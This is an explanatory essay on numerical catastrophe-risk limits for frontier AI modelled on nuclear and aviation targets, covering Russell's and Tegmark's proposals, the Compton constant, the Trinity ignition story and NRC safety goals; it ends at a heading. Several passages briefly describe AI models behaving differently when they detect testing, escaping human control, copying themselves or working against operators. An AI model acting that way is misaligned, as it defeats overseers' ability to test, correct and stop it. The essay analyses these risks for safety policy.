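# Numerical Catastrophe-Risk Limits for AI, on the Model of Nuclear and Aviation Safety

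## What a numerical safety target is

A numerical safety target is a stated maximum probability, or frequency, of a defined harm per unit of exposure, such as a year or a flight hour. Regulators use such targets for machines whose failure can kill many people at once. In American aviation, for example, a fault that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this figure. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly set their own limits on what a model can do, and those limits don't specify a probability of harm.

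Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should have to show before release that the risk of losing control of a system is below a set threshold, the British weekly The New World reports. The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate that risk, according to PC Gamer. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said the industry replies that nobody can make a high-confidence statement about the safety of these systems, so a law requiring one would leave the field to China. Russell agrees that nobody can make such a statement, but he blames the technology the companies chose and sees no reason for regulators to accommodate it. Others doubt how far the methods of reactor and aircraft safety apply to AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nuclear and aerospace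 engineers can specify the ways their machines fail, which is not the case for general-purpose AI. The dispute is therefore partly about whether anyone could produce a credible number for such a system, and partly about what effect a rule requiring one would have if nobody can.

### Risk and the four parts of a target

In safety work, "risk" combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Koessler and colleagues define it this way, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the same definition from the international safety standards. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does this in his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he reckons that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in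 expectation, a thousandth of the world's population.

Multiplying probability by severity can make very different risks look equal. The certain death of eight million people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all eight billion give the same product, though few people would regard them as the same risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that their systems are safe, describes another problem. If the severity of an existential catastrophe is in effect infinite, even a negligible chance of one dominates the calculation. A numerical target avoids the multiplication by fixing the severity as a named harm and limiting only its probability. A regulator concerned with accidents of several sizes can set several pairs of severity and probability, with lower probabilities for higher death tolls. Koessler and colleagues find that this is more common in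 regulation than a single pair, at least for deaths.

A complete target has four parts: the harm, the maximum probability, the unit of exposure and the confidence required.

The harm has to be definite enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. The aviation wording comes close to this, but the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which has circulated in the AI debate, does not. In a blog post about the phrase, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes *are* similarly bad. Harms that people often mention together can also need different limits. An AI system could escape human control without killing everyone, so extinction by that route can be no more probable than loss of control, and may be much less probable. In an interview with NDTV, Russell advised governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

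The maximum probability means little without a unit of exposure. A limit of one in a million per year is strict for most machines, but one in a million per hour comes to almost 0.9% a year for a machine that runs day and night. An AI target could be set per year, per model released or per conversation, and the same number would be lax for one of these units and strict for another. It also matters whose exposure the target covers. If ten developers each keep the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 100 million a year, the public faces a chance of about 1 in 10 million a year.

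Confidence, the part people most often leave out, is how sure a regulator must be that the true probability is below the maximum. A developer might be able to show this at 50% confidence but be far from showing it at 99%.

Koessler and colleagues suggest, as a template for an AI limit, that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points. The template specifies a harm and a number, but anyone enforcing it would still have to settle the period, the level of confidence required and, because it limits an increase, the starting point from which to measure. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers differ on the starting point, with some measuring added risk against human performance, some against their own previous model and some against a competitor's.

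A target can be a goal that engineers design towards, so missing it need not stop the activity. A limit is usually called a risk threshold when exceeding it means that the activity should not go ahead.

### Bounds and estimates

An estimate is a best guess at a probability. A bound is a value that the true probability is shown not to exceed, under stated assumptions or at a stated confidence. If a component fails twice in 1,000 trials, the natural estimate of its failure rate is 0.2%. But the true rate may be higher, because the component may have been lucky to fail only twice. If the true rate were above about 0.63%, 1,000 trials would produce two or fewer failures less than 5% of the time, so an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.63%. If the limit were 0.5%, the component would meet it on the estimate but not on the bound.

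It therefore matters whether a rule requires an estimate of the risk or a bound on it. In ordinary risk management, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a company compares an estimated level of risk with the threshold, and the estimate can come from past data, models or expert judgement. Russell's "high confidence statement" requires a bound, which is harder to establish.

Every bound also rests on assumptions. The engineer with the 1,000 trials assumes that the trials resembled real service. A mathematical proof can give a bound without a confidence level, but that bound holds only if the world matches the proof's description of it. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on proofs about AI because people might be wrong about how the real world works, in which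 case the system might not behave as the proof predicts.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Airlines fly the same type of aircraft many times, so an engineer can calculate how frequently it fails by dividing the number of failures by the number of flight hours. Engineers also use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the frequency of accidents that nobody has yet seen, by combining the probabilities of the smaller events that would lead to them. Some of the inputs may be judgements, but many are measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves.

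Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can compile a record of how often it occurs. A probability for it is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% considers the event as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this as a personal estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Gowers also describes such a probability as a belief when he wonders what he would owe his grandson if he "came to believe" in a 30% chance of extinction within five years.

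A degree of belief can be well or badly founded. If forecasters give 10% to each of many events, about a tenth of those events should happen, and one can check whether they do. Extinction forecasts have no such series to check against, and a good record on elections or share prices is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Informed people can therefore give very different probabilities even when nobody has miscounted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement on what safety researchers should work on, noted that experts do not agree on how likely a loss of control is.

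"10% in a decade" looks like the same kind of number as "one in a billion per flight hour", but it expresses a belief about a single event, while the aviation figure describes something engineers can observe many times over. Comparing the two can still be useful, because a government that must decide has to weigh the possibility of catastrophe somehow, though a good argument could change the first number tenfold.

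### From a span of years to a single year

People tend to give their beliefs about catastrophe for a decade or a half-century, and regulators tend to set limits per year. To compare them one has to convert. Let *P* be the chance of the catastrophe over *T* years, and assume that the yearly chance *p* is the same in each year, provided the catastrophe has not already happened. The chance of getting through all the years is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, and this must equal 1 − *P*. Hence

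*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

For a 20% chance over 50 years, *p* is 1 − 0.8^(1/50), or about 0.45% a year. (Dividing 20% by 50 gives 0.4%, which is slightly too low because 0.4% a year gives a total of only about 18% over 50 years.) The trial limit here is 1 in 100 million a year. According to The New World, Russell has named one in 100 million as an extinction risk that people might accept from AI, and likened it to the risk from an asteroid. A yearly chance of 0.45% is roughly 450,000 times the trial limit. A 10% chance over ten years, the bottom of Hubinger's range, is about 1% a year, or around a million times the limit.

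Spreading the risk evenly over the years is convenient but may be badly wrong. Suppose the whole 20% falls in the five years after some advance in AI. The chance in each of those years is then about 4.4%, ten times the even figure, and close to zero in the other 45. An annual limit would have to hold in the worst year, so it could be much harder to meet than the average risk implies. A figure that doesn't state a period can't be converted to an annual one. The New World compares Russell's one in 100 million with the risk "closer to one in 10" that some chief executives acknowledge. The ratio is ten million only if both numbers cover the same length of time.

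### The AI systems in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models.

Frontier models in late 2026 work as agents, carrying out tasks with growing autonomy and acting directly on the computer systems people connect them to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), whose steering committee includes Russell and Tegmark, reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Models outscore experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Developers use AI for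 major parts of their own safety and oversight work. Models that anyone can download and modify are three to 12 months behind the best.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. Developers of frontier models today use empirical alignment, which means training, testing and monitoring a system without a proof that it will behave as intended. Russell would prefer systems that are safe by construction. A model may be able to tell when it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would in use. This weakness of the empirical approach has become more pressing as models improve. Bengio and colleagues call it evaluation awareness and want tests that are more resistant to it.

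Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The 2025 Singapore statement judged that AI could not yet cause this. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that capabilities and behaviours that undermine control had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and called them early warnings.

Frontier AI is a good example of an open-ended system, one whose tasks, users and surroundings nobody can list in advance. Ziosi and colleagues observe that its capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they attach and what other software it interacts with, and that other firms adapt the same model to quite different industries. Safety-critical industries, by contrast, judge acceptable risk within a specific intended context.

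A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It may or may not include a numerical bound. For an open-ended system, whoever writes the case must first decide which uses it covers, which is difficult.

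## What advocates ask of AI developers

Russell and Tegmark have made their demand in talks, interviews and short published statements, and the wording varies. The differences matter because a limit on the probability of extinction is a different rule from a limit on the probability of loss of control, and a company could meet a requirement to calculate a probability without showing that it is low.

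### Russell's demand for proof

In the 2024 talk, Russell gave no number. He said that AI would have to become much more like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers can analyse the whole structure of what they build. He proposed "red lines", a list of obviously unacceptable behaviours that a regulator can define clearly. His examples were AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on building biological weapons. The developer would have to show in advance, with high confidence, that its system will not cross these lines. Russell preferred this to requiring proof that a system is "safe", because he considered the word too general and its meaning dependent on context and culture. As a backup, he suggested a violation detector that nobody can remove, and an off switch.

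Russell used a parable to defend his view that companies which cannot comply should change their technology. In it, the aviation industry gives up on machines and breeds ever larger birds until some can carry passengers. The breeders ask the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify the birds. It refuses, because in tests the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and it tells the breeders to come back when they can prove that accidents will be very rare. The breeders then lobby Congress and get rid of the rules. The parable is persuasive partly because everyone knows that aeroplanes work. Russell's alternative to current AI is a system that is uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them, and he said it was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

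Later in 2024 Russell passed a similar judgement on the whole industry. He was one of seven experts whom the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, asked to grade the safety practices of six AI companies. In a comment published with the results in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), he said that none of the companies' current activity provides "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He said such a guarantee did not seem possible while companies build AI as "giant black boxes" (systems whose inner workings people cannot follow) trained on vast quantities of data, and he expected the difficulty to grow with the size of the systems. He added, more tentatively, that the current direction might never support the necessary guarantees, "in which case it's really a dead end". This last point is a conjecture, unlike his observation that no company had a quantitative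 guarantee in 2024, which a single counterexample would refute.

### From meltdown to extinction

Russell gave figures for this demand in late 2025, in an interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* reports his argument that if people think an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, then an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that "our AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

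The first step sets the limit for extinction ten to a hundred times lower than the limit for a meltdown. Russell gave no formula for this factor, which is modest. A limit that shrank in proportion to the number of deaths would be far lower, since extinction would kill eight billion people and a meltdown only a tiny fraction of that number.

The conclusion also depends on how dangerous AI is now. Whitworth lists three company heads' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, without giving a period for any of them: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell's multiples fit a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100,000 times the looser of his two limits and a million times the stricter one. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is about the same, so he may have had something similar in mind, but Whitworth doesn't report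 how he calculated them.

It is also unclear which systems Russell meant. He told Whitworth he was sceptical that chatbots built on large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full capabilities of the human mind. The executives' estimates include systems that nobody has yet built, so they are poor evidence that the chatbots on sale in 2025 were a million times too dangerous, though they may be good evidence about where the companies were heading.

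Russell applied the same figure, 1 in 100 million, to loss of control in a December 2025 comment published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). He asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk to that level, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He said the companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". The limit he asked for is stricter than the looser one he gave Whitworth, because losing control need not end in extinction.

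The reactor figure has changed too. At a conference in Munich in January 2026, Russell put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year, ten times what he had told Whitworth. Koch writes in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, her column about the event for The New World, that he tolerates that risk because the benefit of nuclear power is clear and its safeguards are quantifiable. A month later he was back to one in ten million, according to the news report *AI safety concerns highlighted at New Delhi summit*. His limit for extinction began at 1 in 100 million both in the interview and in Munich, even though the reactor figures differed. This suggests that the limit is his own judgement about extinction, and that he uses the reactor comparison to make it look reasonable.

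Another of his comparisons implies an even higher standard. Russell told Whitworth that living with AI more powerful than people would be like the whole world boarding an aeroplane that takes off and never lands. It would have to "work perfectly for ever", and nobody should board without being "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". No annual limit above zero can guarantee perfect safety for ever. At 1 in 100 million a year, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 1% after a million years. Few regulators plan that far ahead, so the numerical limit is a more practical demand than perfect safety.

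### Tegmark's two proposals

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without quantitative bounds on how many people will suffer bad side effects. He considered this the minimum. He would prefer proof that the laws of physics make a harm impossible, even for an opponent with superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect). Researchers working on what is now called guaranteed safe AI are trying to develop such proofs.

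Comparing AI with drugs sets a less demanding standard than comparing it with reactors. A drug company has to find out how common the side effects are, but a regulator may still approve a drug with frequent side effects if it helps enough patients. Tegmark set no maximum risk in the talk. Read literally, his rule would let a developer release AGI with good evidence that the chance of catastrophe is at most 5%, which is presumably not what he wants. Drug trials also measure how often side effects occur, and no trial could measure such a frequency for the arrival of superintelligence.

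In 2025 Tegmark made a second proposal, that companies should calculate the risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper he wrote with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines the Compton constant as the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. The paper notes that experts disagree widely about its value. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has put it high enough to make loss of control the default outcome, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers it negligible. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that companies building superintelligence must calculate the constant as a percentage, and that "we feel good about it" is not enough. He said his own calculations had given a 90% probability that a highly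 advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the political will for global safety rules.

A company could satisfy this second proposal by publishing a figure of 20%. The calculation is meant to alarm governments into acting and doesn't itself stop anyone from building AI systems. The proposal also requires an estimate, whereas Russell asks for a bound.

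The Compton constant has no unit of time, because it describes a single attempt to keep a superintelligent system under control. Engels and colleagues show how to add one. Suppose that people make such an attempt at regular intervals of length *τ*, that each attempt fails with probability *p*, and that one failure means losing control for good. The probability of still being in control after a time *t* is then

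*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

They define the control half-life as the time at which this falls to one half. It equals *τ* multiplied by log(½)/log(1 − *p*). With one attempt a year, the half-life is about six and a half years if *p* is 10%, and about 69 million years if *p* is 1 in 100 million. Making attempts twice as often halves the half-life, so a limit on each system would have to come with some limit on how many systems companies build. Engels and colleagues also try to estimate *p* from games in which weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, and a later section examines that calculation.

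### The Trinity test and the number three in a million

Arthur Compton, after whom Tegmark named the constant, was a physicist who directed part of the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, told him that the bomb might set fire to the air. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller had first raised the idea with about eight physicists at Berkeley. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this reaction, the energy released might spread the reaction through the air around the planet.

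Bethe did the first calculations and found ignition of the atmosphere "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski, whom Teller put on the problem at Los Alamos, later did better ones. By the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi was taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe worried that the bomb would not go off.

The number came much later, from a 1959 magazine article in which the writer Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would not go ahead if the chance that the explosion would vaporise the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was "slightly less", and the project continued. Some later writers misquote Compton's limit. Horgan and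 The Guardian give one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and Engels and colleagues give 3 in 100,000, which is ten times larger.

Physicists who knew the calculations rejected Buck's figure. Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely". He was blunter after Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," Bethe replied, according to Inside Science. He also said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations. Engels and colleagues themselves call the story apocryphal.

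Bethe saw no probability in the calculations because of how they were done. In a 1946 report, three Manhattan Project scientists compared the energy that heated air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. This bound rests on physical theory, and the remaining doubt is whether the theory and the assumptions were right. The scientists acknowledged that doubt at the end of the report, where they noted that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and called for further work.

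The history gives Tegmark less support than the name "Compton constant" suggests. If Bethe was right, nobody ever calculated one for the atomic bomb. The physicists had a theory of nuclear reactions good enough to rule the disaster out, and AI developers have no comparable theory of what their systems will do. Buck's story still describes the procedure that Russell and Tegmark want, in which somebody sets a limit, somebody calculates the risk, and the project stops if the risk is too high. The limit in her story is 300 times Russell's annual limit of 1 in 100 million, although it covered one explosion and his would apply every year.

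### How the versions compare

| Version | Harm | Level and unit | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, talk, 2024 | Crossing a red line, such as copying itself without permission | No number; "high confidence" | Prove in advance that the system will not cross it |
| Russell to Whitworth, 2025 | Extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | Not stated |
| Russell for the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Loss of control | 1 in 100 million a year | Prove that it can reduce the risk to this level |
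| Russell in Munich, from Koch, 2026 | Loss of control for the rule, extinction for the number | 1 in 100 million; no period given | Show before deployment that the risk is below the limit |
| Tegmark, *Provably Safe AI* | Not defined | No number | Provide a quantitative bound; without one, AGI is illegal |
| Tegmark to The Guardian, 2025 | Loss of control of a superintelligence | No maximum; a percentage | Calculate the probability |

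When Russell and Tegmark say who must provide evidence about a system's risk, they name the developer, so a regulator would not have to prove that the system is dangerous. They differ most on what the developer must provide. Russell wants proof that the risk is low, while Tegmark has asked at different times for a physical proof, a bound of any size and a calculated percentage.

Advocates also cite different figures for the industries they want AI to imitate. Engels and colleagues write that the United States requires reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the meltdown figure Russell gave Whitworth. For aircraft, they cite a limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour on the fatality rate, ten thousand times the one in a billion that Koessler and colleagues cite for catastrophic faults. These figures may not conflict, because damage to a reactor core need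 not harm anyone outside the plant, and fatality rates and fault rates measure different things. But someone who says that AI should be "as safe as a reactor" could mean any of several limits.

### The comparison in public debate

In 2026 the comparison reached a much larger audience. In February, Bove (2026) reported Russell's remark that governments which let private companies gamble with every human life are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" (*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised five leading companies for safety frameworks that sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction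 risk while publicly backing Coxon.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article on the reaction, made the comparison for general readers, saying that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

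Hardly anyone thinks a 10% chance of extinction is acceptable. The hard part of Russell's demand is deciding what evidence would show that the chance is lower, and this popular version, with its comparison to Boeing, doesn't help with that. Axios also noted that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Under Russell's rule, that uncertainty counts against the developer, because a company that is deeply uncertain about the risk cannot show that it is small.

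### The argument in four premises

Russell and Tegmark don't set their case out formally, but one can write the argument they share as four numbered premises:

1. Other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, meet numerical safety targets.
2. AI that could cause a catastrophe should meet a target at least as strict.
3. Empirical alignment cannot show that an AI system meets such a target.
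4. Therefore nobody should build or release such AI until something can show it.

The sections that follow test these premises in order.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, but the word "meet" in it is ambiguous. A regulator might refuse a licence to any plant whose calculated risk is over the limit, or might treat the limit as a goal and license the plant on other grounds. If regulators mostly treat it as a goal, Russell is asking AI companies for something that reactor operators don't have to provide.

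Premise 2 is a judgement about what people should tolerate. The main argument for it is that extinction is worse than any meltdown and irreversible. An opponent can answer that people accept reactors partly for their benefits, as Russell said in Munich, and that a limit for AI should account for the lives AI might save. The level of the limit also affects premise 3. A developer might be able to show by testing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, but have no hope of showing that it happens less than once in 100 million.

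Premise 4 does not simply follow from the other three, because it also decides what happens when nobody can show that a system is safe. The system may still be safe, but advocates would make the developer wait. Somebody who accepts the first three premises could still reject this one, for example by arguing that a less careful rival would go ahead. "Build or release" covers two different rules. In Munich Russell spoke of proof before deployment, which would leave a company free to train a dangerous system and use it internally, where it might escape. Tegmark's proposal would make AGI itself illegal without bounds, and in October 2025 Russell signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until people can do it safely. Russell expects the wait to end if researchers change course. He told Whitworth that AI can be both superintelligent and safe, by a "long, narrow, difficult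 technology path" that the industry is not following.

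## What nuclear regulators do with numerical targets

Engineers can't measure how often a new type of reactor melts down by watching it run. A plant that melted down on average once in 10,000 years would probably run for its whole life without a meltdown, and so would one that melted down ten times as often. Engineers therefore calculate the frequency by probabilistic risk assessment, and regulators in the United States and Britain compare the result with published figures. Whether reactors "meet" numerical targets, as stated in premise 1, depends on what a regulator does when the calculated frequency is too high.

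### How engineers calculate the frequency of an accident

An assessment starts with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and an estimate of how often each one happens. For each event, analysts work out which safety systems would have to fail for the reactor core to be damaged. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the failure of those systems back to the faults that could cause it. Where several faults must all occur, the analysts multiply their probabilities, provided the faults are independent. Where any one fault would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is nearly exact when these are small. They then add up the results for all the initiating events to get the core-damage frequency.

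A hypothetical reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years on average, and then needs at least one of its two diesel generators to keep cooling the core. Each generator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start because of a fault of its own. If these were the only faults, the frequency of core damage would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

But one cause can also disable both generators. A technician may make the same mistake on each, or a flood may fill the room where they both stand. Suppose this happens 1 in every 1,000 times the plant needs them. The fault tree now has two branches, and the analyst adds their probabilities.

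| Route to core damage | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Each generator fails by itself | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| One cause disables both | 0.1 × 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Total | 0.00001 + 0.0001 | about 1 in 9,000 a year |

The shared cause is ten times rarer than the failure of either generator, yet it accounts for about 91% of the risk. Making each generator ten times as reliable, or adding a third in the same room, would only bring the total down to about 1 in 1,000. The engineer has to deal with the shared cause, for example by moving one generator to higher ground.

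The chance that a shared cause disables both generators matters most to the total and is the hardest to estimate. Operators test their generators regularly, so they have good records of how often one fails. But both seldom fail together, so analysts have to pool the few cases from many plants and use their judgement. If the shared cause disabled both on 1 in 200 occasions instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. An analyst who overlooked the shared cause would report 1 in 100,000 without making any arithmetic error.

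### Farmer's curve and the Reactor Safety Study

American regulators licensed their first power reactors without any such calculation. They required designs that could cope with certain severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions. They also required several layers of protection, so that one failure would not be enough to harm the public. This principle, defence in depth, is still central to reactor regulation. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2025, regulators in those years did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?"

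In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed separating acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones with a line on a graph. One axis showed the size of an accident, measured by the radioactive iodine it would release, and the other showed its frequency. Farmer made the line steep, so that a release ten times as large had to be about 30 times as rare.

Designers could not use such a line properly until someone could calculate the frequencies. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first to do this for whole plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American reactors and put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The study's public summary compared the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would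 kill 1,000 people with the chance that a meteorite would.

Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the study, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 Lewis's group endorsed the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The group was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty, citing poor statistics and a lack of data among other reasons.

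Rasmussen's treatment of shared causes shows how little evidence a number could be based on. Where data were lacking, his team sometimes calculated the probability of two systems both failing under two extreme assumptions, that they fail independently and that the second always fails when the first does, and took the geometric mean. For the two generators above, the extremes are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the rule gives 1 in 1,000 without using any information about floods or technicians.

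The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident improved the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. The calculations had been more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for estimating its total risk.

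### The American safety goals

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island urged the NRC to say more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had a trial set of figures ready in October 1980. For each risk, the committee proposed a goal and a higher limit beyond which the NRC would not accept a plant. It based some of the figures on a comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between ten and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so for the same output of nuclear power it proposed a limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

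The NRC adopted goals without the limits. It issued a trial policy in 1983 and a final one in 1986. The final policy has two goals in words: that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and that their risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
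- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Later guidance for new types of reactor, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, translates these into annual risks to an individual of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people an accident affects, so it is no stricter for a plant near a city than for one in a desert. The objectives also do not cover land contamination, although NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much this can harm a society.

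The 1983 policy also set the objective that a reactor's yearly chance of a large-scale core melt should normally stay below 1 in 10,000. The NRC dropped this number from the final policy in 1986 and wrote instead that it aimed to give reasonable assurance that severe core damage would not happen at an American plant. In 1990 it brought the number back as guidance for its staff, calling it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

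The NRC had more difficulty setting a target for large releases of radiation. In 1986 it suggested a maximum frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year and asked its staff to study the idea. The staff spent years trying to define a "large release". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC let them stop work on it. The staff later chose to use large early releases, in which radiation escapes before people nearby have had time to evacuate. Since 1997 their guideline for these releases has been 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

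### Goals, not limits

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. A plant that complies with the NRC's regulations is presumed safe enough, and most of those regulations cover things like containment buildings, backup systems and the quality of parts. The Commission decided in 1990 that its numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements", because the uncertainties in the calculations were too large. Travers (2001), the head of the NRC's staff, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a draft revision of the 1986 policy, that the "safety goals are not limits, but goals." The Commission did not issue the revision, for reasons unrelated to this point, and the 1986 policy still stands.

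The figures nevertheless affect decisions. The NRC uses them to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. It also uses them when deciding whether to impose a new requirement on existing plants. Such a requirement must usually increase safety substantially and justify its cost. Lowering the core-damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial. Travers described this use as guidance on "how far to go" with improvements, so the NRC can also use the figures to decide when it can stop asking for more.

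The figures apply when an operator wants to alter a plant. The NRC's guidance on such changes is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*. In a 1997 draft, the staff proposed that a plant with a core-damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, or a large early release frequency above 1 in 100,000, would not have to close but should make only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same.

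Even where the numerical target matters, the NRC compares it with an estimate of the plant's risk. The 1986 policy calls for mean values, which average over the analysts' uncertainty about the inputs. It also calls for decision-makers to examine that uncertainty and support the result with other engineering arguments. Russell asks AI developers to establish a bound on risk, but a plant can meet the NRC's objective without one.

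The goals also leave out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The NRC explained in 1983 that it had no basis for measuring these risks, and the draft of 2001 repeated the point. A saboteur can choose the worst moment and disable both generators on purpose, so records of past failures are little help in predicting an attack, and multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would be meaningless. The NRC instead deals with attackers through security rules, which require operators to be able to defend their plants against a force of a specified kind. The exclusion matters for AI because a criminal who misuses a model, or a model that works against its operators, resembles a saboteur more than a worn-out pump.

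### The British limits and objectives

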